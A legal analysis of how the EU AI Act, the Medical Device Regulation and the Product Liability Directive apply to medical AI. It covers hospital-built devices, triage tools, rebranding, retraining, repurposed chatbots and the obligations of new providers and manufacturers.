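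The MDCG concludes that a device a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR is not a high-risk AI system, because no notified body has to assess it. This seems right for Article 6(1) of the AI Act, although the risk to patients is arguably the same whoever wrote the software. Under the European Commission's draft, a manufacturer cannot escape high-risk status by choosing a different assessment procedure, but the hospital is not choosing between procedures, because the MDR does not require it to go through any.

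If the Lyon hospital buys a fracture detector, Article 26 obliges it to assign trained people to oversee the software. Article 26 does not apply if the hospital builds its own, even though nobody outside the hospital has checked the product. The MDCG appears to have seen this problem, because it promised further guidance on in-house AI, citing its "inherent possible risks".

The exemption is also easy to lose. Fracture detectors are already on sale, so the hospital would struggle to justify building one for ordinary X-rays, though it might be able to justify one for children with a rare bone disease. The exemption ends if the hospital shares the software with a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity. The software would then need assessment by a notified body and become high-risk under Article 6(1).

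The MDCG's conclusion does not hold for a triage system that the hospital builds to rank patients arriving in its emergency department. The system needs no notified body, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), but it is high-risk under Article 6(2) because of its use. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft gives this use as an example. The MDCG's view that the device route prevails does not change the result, because it applies only to systems that fall under both routes, and this one falls only under the Annex III route.

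Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A system that influences who sees a doctor first is unlikely to qualify. A tool that books appointments might, but the draft already excludes such tools from the triage category. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, and ranking patients by their predicted health very likely counts as profiling.

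The hospital is then both provider and deployer, because it developed the system, put it into service for its own use, and uses it under its own authority. The definition of provider requires a "name or trademark", which the hospital might argue an internal tool lacks. That argument is weak for an in-house device, because the MDR requires the hospital to publish its name as the manufacturing institution.

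As provider, the hospital must meet the same AI Act requirements as a company for risk management, data governance, technical documentation and quality management by 2 December 2027, the date for Annex III systems. The MDCG's answer on conformity assessment implies that the hospital could assess the system itself, without a notified body. It would also have to affix a CE marking under the AI Act to a product that the MDR exempts from one. As deployer, the hospital must fulfil the duties in Article 26, do the impact assessment and tell patients about the system. Some of these duties become formalities, since informing the provider may mean notifying the hospital's own IT department, but the hospital must still alert the authorities.

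Many in-house systems begin as research projects, and the AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university hospital can therefore test its ranking on old patient records without becoming the provider of a high-risk system. The exemption no longer applies once staff use the ranking to decide which patients to treat first.

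## When another company or a hospital becomes the provider

A company can also take on the manufacturer's or provider's role through what it does to someone else's finished product. Article 16(1) of both the MDR and the IVDR lists the same three acts that give a distributor, an importer or anyone else the manufacturer's obligations. Article 25(1) of the AI Act has a similar list for the provider's obligations and names deployers, so it can apply to hospitals.

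| Act | MDR and IVDR, Article 16(1) | AI Act, Article 25(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebranding | Selling a device under one's own name, unless an agreement keeps the manufacturer responsible and the label names it | Putting one's name on a high-risk system, "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations otherwise |
| Modification | Modifying a device in a way that may affect its compliance | Making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk |
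| New purpose | Changing the intended purpose of a device | Changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk |

### Selling the software under a new name

If the Munich distributor sells the fracture detector under its own brand, it takes on the manufacturer's obligations under the MDR. It can avoid this by agreeing with the Seoul company that the Seoul company will keep those obligations and be named as the manufacturer on the label.

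The AI Act is less clear, because its rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". This could mean that a contract can leave the Seoul company as the provider, or only that the two companies may divide the work between themselves while the Munich firm still answers to the authorities.

The wider reading seems better, although no court has ruled on it. On the narrower reading, the words would add nothing, because companies don't need the Act's permission to divide work between themselves. The narrower reading would also work badly for devices. Under Article 43(3), the AI Act assessment is part of the device assessment, which the manufacturer undergoes. If the Seoul company stayed the manufacturer while the Munich firm became the provider, the Munich firm would have no device assessment of its own. The narrower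 reading still has some support, because companies cannot normally sign away duties they owe to the public, and Article 25(2) ends the first provider's role whenever someone rebrands the system, with no exception for contracts.

One contract can probably satisfy both laws if it meets the MDR's stricter conditions. It should give the Seoul company all the obligations of both manufacturer and provider and require that company's name on the label. The AI Act's rebranding rule has no label condition, but Article 16 of the Act already requires a provider to put its name and contact address on the system, its packaging or its documents. The Munich firm would be wise to add a right of access to the technical file, in case an authority takes the narrower view.

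Only distributors and importers can use the MDR's exception. A hospital group that resold the detector to independent clinics under its own name would take on the manufacturer's obligations regardless of the terms of its contract.

The AI Act's rule, by contrast, does not require a sale. If the Lyon hospital puts its logo on the login screen, the MDR's rule does not apply, because the hospital has not made the device available on the market under its name. Read literally, the AI Act's rule does apply, because the hospital has put its trademark on a high-risk system. An authority seems very unlikely to treat the hospital as the provider for that reason, and a sentence in the purchase contract should remove the doubt.

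### Changing the software

Under the MDR, it is enough that a modification *may* affect compliance. Ampovska (2026) points out in *From user to manufacturer* that it need not actually do so. The AI Act requires a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's technical requirements or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

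The MDCG calls substantial modification an autonomous concept, so how the MDR treats a change does not settle how the AI Act treats it. Some changes could therefore make a firm a manufacturer under the MDR but not a provider under the AI Act. Three changes that a hospital or distributor might make to the fracture detector show how the tests work.

Retraining the model on local scans would normally meet both laws' tests. It may affect the device's performance, which is enough for the MDR. It also uses training data that nobody examined in the initial assessment and changes the accuracy figures in the technical file, so it affects compliance with the AI Act's rules on data and accuracy. This holds even if average results improve, because the model can still get worse for one group of patients.

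Raising the alert threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more fractures. If the Seoul company offers a range of settings and the notified body has assessed the whole range, a hospital that picks a value within it is simply using the product. If the hospital edits a file to go beyond the range, it has modified the device under the MDR and very likely made a substantial modification under the AI Act. The case is harder if the settings menu allows values that nobody tested. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that adjusting a system through the vendor's own interface can change its risks even when the code and training data stay the same.

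Translating a device's information or interface usually does not make a company its manufacturer or provider. Article 16(2) of the MDR excludes translation of the manufacturer's information from the modifications that count. The exclusion clearly covers the instructions, but less clearly covers text inside the program, because translating that text changes the software. The AI Act has no such exclusion and hardly needs one, because an accurate translation does not affect compliance. An inaccurate translation might affect it. For example, if "no fracture detected" became "no fracture", radiologists could trust the result too much.

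A distributor that translates the instructions or changes the outer packaging still has duties under Article 16(3) and (4) of the MDR. It must:

- state on the device, its packaging or an accompanying document what it did, with its name and address;
- have a quality management system that keeps translations accurate and the device in its original condition;
- tell the manufacturer and the national authority at least 28 days before it sells the relabelled or repackaged device;
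- give the authority, within the same period, a notified body's certificate for that quality system.

The AI Act has no such intermediate level. A distributor that translates the instructions keeps its ordinary duties unless the change is substantial enough to make the distributor the provider.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, planned changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider describes them in the technical documentation and the notified body assesses them at the start. The MDCG's FAQ is not binding, but it says fairly explicitly that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. Ampovska, however, reads it as leaving that point open. The Seoul company could use such a plan to let hospitals recalibrate the detector on local X-rays within fixed limits, and a hospital that stayed within them should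 not become the provider.

These tests apply to one system at a time, which is a weakness when a hospital connects several. Schnurr describes a surgical pathway in which one program scores patients' risk before an operation, and others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first program updates it under an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other programs now receive scores that differ from those their makers used in testing, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Under the definition in Article 3(23), there may be no substantial modification to any of the programs. The MDCG's answer on monitoring helps a little, because the MDCG expects manufacturers to look, where relevant, for interactions with other AI systems.

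### What should count as substantial

The definition does not specify how much a change must "affect" compliance. Schnurr suggests looking for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The AI Office could also list examples of changes that do and do not count, as the MDCG has done for software changes under the MDR's transitional rules.

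Schnurr also wants the definition to exclude routine updates, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and software companies benefit from a high threshold. It is still a good argument for medical software, because an outdated model can also harm patients. But a provider could replace a whole model through small updates without ever making a substantial modification. Schnurr proposes checking periodically whether the updates add up to one, which seems worth the extra paperwork for a device that informs diagnoses.

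Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25, but sets no deadline for either. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, lists both as planned. According to Ampovska, the guidelines on substantial modification had not appeared by July 2026. Neither set appears to have come out by early December. Device makers may have to wait longer, because the MDCG intends to assess how the guidelines on substantial modification apply to devices only after the Commission has published them.

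### Giving the software a new purpose

If the Munich distributor starts advertising the fracture detector as a tool for finding bone tumours, it changes the device's intended purpose and takes on the manufacturer's obligations under the MDR, even when the software stays the same.

The AI Act covers this case less directly. Article 25(1)(c), the rule on new purposes, applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, and the detector was already high-risk. The Munich firm can therefore become the provider only through the rule on substantial modification. The definition of substantial modification includes changes that modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. But it begins with "a change to an AI system", and the firm may have changed only its brochure.

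A literal reading leaves a gap. The Munich firm would be the manufacturer of a tumour detector, while the Seoul company remained the provider of a product it never offered. Treating the declared purpose as part of the system makes more sense, because the conformity assessment tests the system for that purpose. Otherwise, a firm that repurposed harmless software would face heavier duties than one that repurposed a high-risk device. It would help if the planned guidelines settled this.

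Article 25(1)(c), which explicitly includes general-purpose AI systems, fits better when a start-up takes a general-purpose chatbot and sells it for diagnosing patients. Diagnostic software normally needs assessment by a notified body, so the new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk and the start-up its provider. If the start-up sells the product under its own name, it is also the manufacturer under the ordinary definition in Article 2(30) of the MDR. Article 16 of the MDR does not apply, because the chatbot was not previously a device.

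A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot what might explain a patient's symptoms does not become a provider, because one doctor's question does not change the purpose that the provider declared. Ampovska similarly concludes that, in product liability, a doctor who uses a product outside its purpose without altering it remains under national malpractice law, where the patient has to prove fault.

A hospital that gives all its doctors a prepared prompt for diagnosing patients with the chatbot falls between the doctor and the start-up. It sells nothing, but a sale cannot be necessary, because Article 25(1)(c) covers deployers. In Schnurr's recruitment example, a company that builds a tool around a chatbot to rank job applicants becomes a provider, but the answer is unclear if its staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs. The hospital looks more like the company with the ranking tool,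 because it writes the prompt and tells doctors to use it. Even so, it becomes a provider only if the resulting tool is high-risk, which is normally true of an in-house triage tool but not of an in-house diagnostic tool.

AI agents make the question harder because they can plan and act without instructions for each step. A hospital might install one to manage its email and find that it has begun to sort patients' messages by medical urgency. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such systems because nobody decided to give them the new purpose. A hospital would find it harder to argue that nobody chose the purpose if it noticed the sorting and let it continue.

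### What the new provider takes on

The new provider has all the obligations in Article 16 of the AI Act. It must ensure that the system meets the technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep the documentation, affix the CE marking and correct any failures. After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) also requires a new conformity assessment. The MDCG notes that this applies even if the modified system stays with its current deployer.

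Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, under which the assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. The Munich firm could reuse the security tests for its tumour detector, but it would need new clinical evidence. For its quality system, the firm can follow a harmonised standard, which would give it a presumption of compliance. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the first such standard under the Act, on quality management, appeared that month and that the others were still in development.

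The Seoul company stops being the provider, but only "of that specific AI system". If one hospital retrains its copy, the company remains the provider of every unmodified copy elsewhere. Article 16 of the MDR, by contrast, gives the new party the manufacturer's obligations without ending those of the original manufacturer, so the Seoul company would presumably still have to investigate a fault in the part of the software that the hospital did not change.

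The first provider must also help its successor. Article 25(2) already required cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, and in the Omnibus the European Union spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, for example for testing and validation.

The Omnibus also added breaches of this duty to the list of infringements in Article 99(4), which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the lower figure is the limit. The MDR has no equivalent duty, so a firm that becomes a manufacturer under Article 16 must obtain the technical file by agreement.

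This obligation can be awkward for the Seoul company, which may not have agreed to the change and may now face a competitor. It might not even know about the change, because, as Schnurr observes, the Act does not appear to require the modifier to notify the original provider. The company still has a reason to cooperate, because it has a duty to protect patients and knows best where the detector fails.

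An exception applies if the first provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The laboratory behind the chatbot might use this exception by ruling out medical diagnosis in its terms of use, but the Seoul company could not, because its detector is already high-risk. Schnurr asks where such a restriction must appear and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. The laboratory would have trouble showing that its ban was clear if its advertising showed doctors diagnosing patients with the chatbot. Even a clear ban may not end the laboratory's duties if the start-up builds the chatbot into its product, because the rule on supplier agreements in Article 25(4) has no such exception.

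The exception is also carelessly drafted. Where it applies, none of paragraph 2 does, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. Read literally, this means a laboratory would remain a provider of the start-up's product if it had forbidden medical use, but not if it had allowed it. That cannot be the intention, and the exception's closing words refer only to cooperation and documentation. The European Commission's summary of Article 25 also treats the original provider as relieved of its obligations, without qualification.

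### When the Lyon hospital alters a certified device

Suppose the Lyon hospital retrains its copy of the fracture detector on its own X-rays, which the Seoul company had not planned for, and uses the retrained software only on its own patients. The retraining is a substantial modification, but the hospital becomes the provider only if the system "remains" high-risk. That depends on whether the retrained software is now an in-house device.

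The altered detector is arguably no longer high-risk. Recital 30 of the MDR refers to hospitals modifying devices in-house as well as making them. If the detector meets the conditions of Article 5(5) of the MDR, no notified body has to assess it, so it does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The word "remains" also implies that some modifications can take a system out of the high-risk category, and Schnurr agrees that the definition of substantial modification allows for this.

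On the other side, Article 5(5) covers devices "manufactured and used only within health institutions", and a company in Seoul manufactured this one. The software is still of a type that normally needs a notified body. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft gives the conformity assessment condition a broad meaning, which may favour treating the detector as high-risk, although the reported passage does not concern altered devices. The opposite view would also have the strange result that the hospital could avoid both the provider's obligations and its deployer duties for high-risk systems by retraining the detector without outside checks.

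The literal reading is probably right where the hospital meets the conditions of Article 5(5), because Article 6(1) makes high-risk status depend on what the device law requires. But few hospitals will meet those conditions for an ordinary fracture detector, and the Lyon hospital would have to justify why even the version it bought does not serve its patients well enough. If it cannot, the MDR applies in full, a notified body must assess the altered detector, and the hospital becomes both manufacturer and provider. It would be easier to ask the Seoul company to retrain the detector.

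A hospital that is not a provider under the AI Act may still be liable as a manufacturer if a patient sues. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer, whether or not the product is high-risk under the AI Act.

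Ampovska applies the rule to a hospital that buys a certified program for finding lung nodules on CT scans. Its radiologists worry about the program's performance on their mostly elderly patients and retrain it on 5,000 local scans. Six months later, the program misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses. Ampovska concludes that the hospital is liable as a manufacturer. The hospital could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not modified, but here the retraining introduced the bias that caused the miss.

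Ampovska's conclusion is persuasive, but the choice of criteria for deciding whether the retraining was substantial is doubtful. They come from the General Product Safety Regulation, which mainly concerns consumer products. The MDR and the AI Act seem better suited to a program that hospitals use, though retraining would probably meet their tests too. Ampovska also treats the return to clinical use as sufficient, but the directive requires that the program be put into service in the course of a commercial activity, and a public hospital might argue that it did not do this.

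The original manufacturer's consent to a modification can change who is liable. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product when it authorises a modification, and the German government's draft law of December 2025, which Ampovska describes, would keep a consenting manufacturer liable. The Lyon hospital therefore has a second reason to get the Seoul company's written agreement before retraining, and the Seoul company has a reason to test the retrained version before agreeing.
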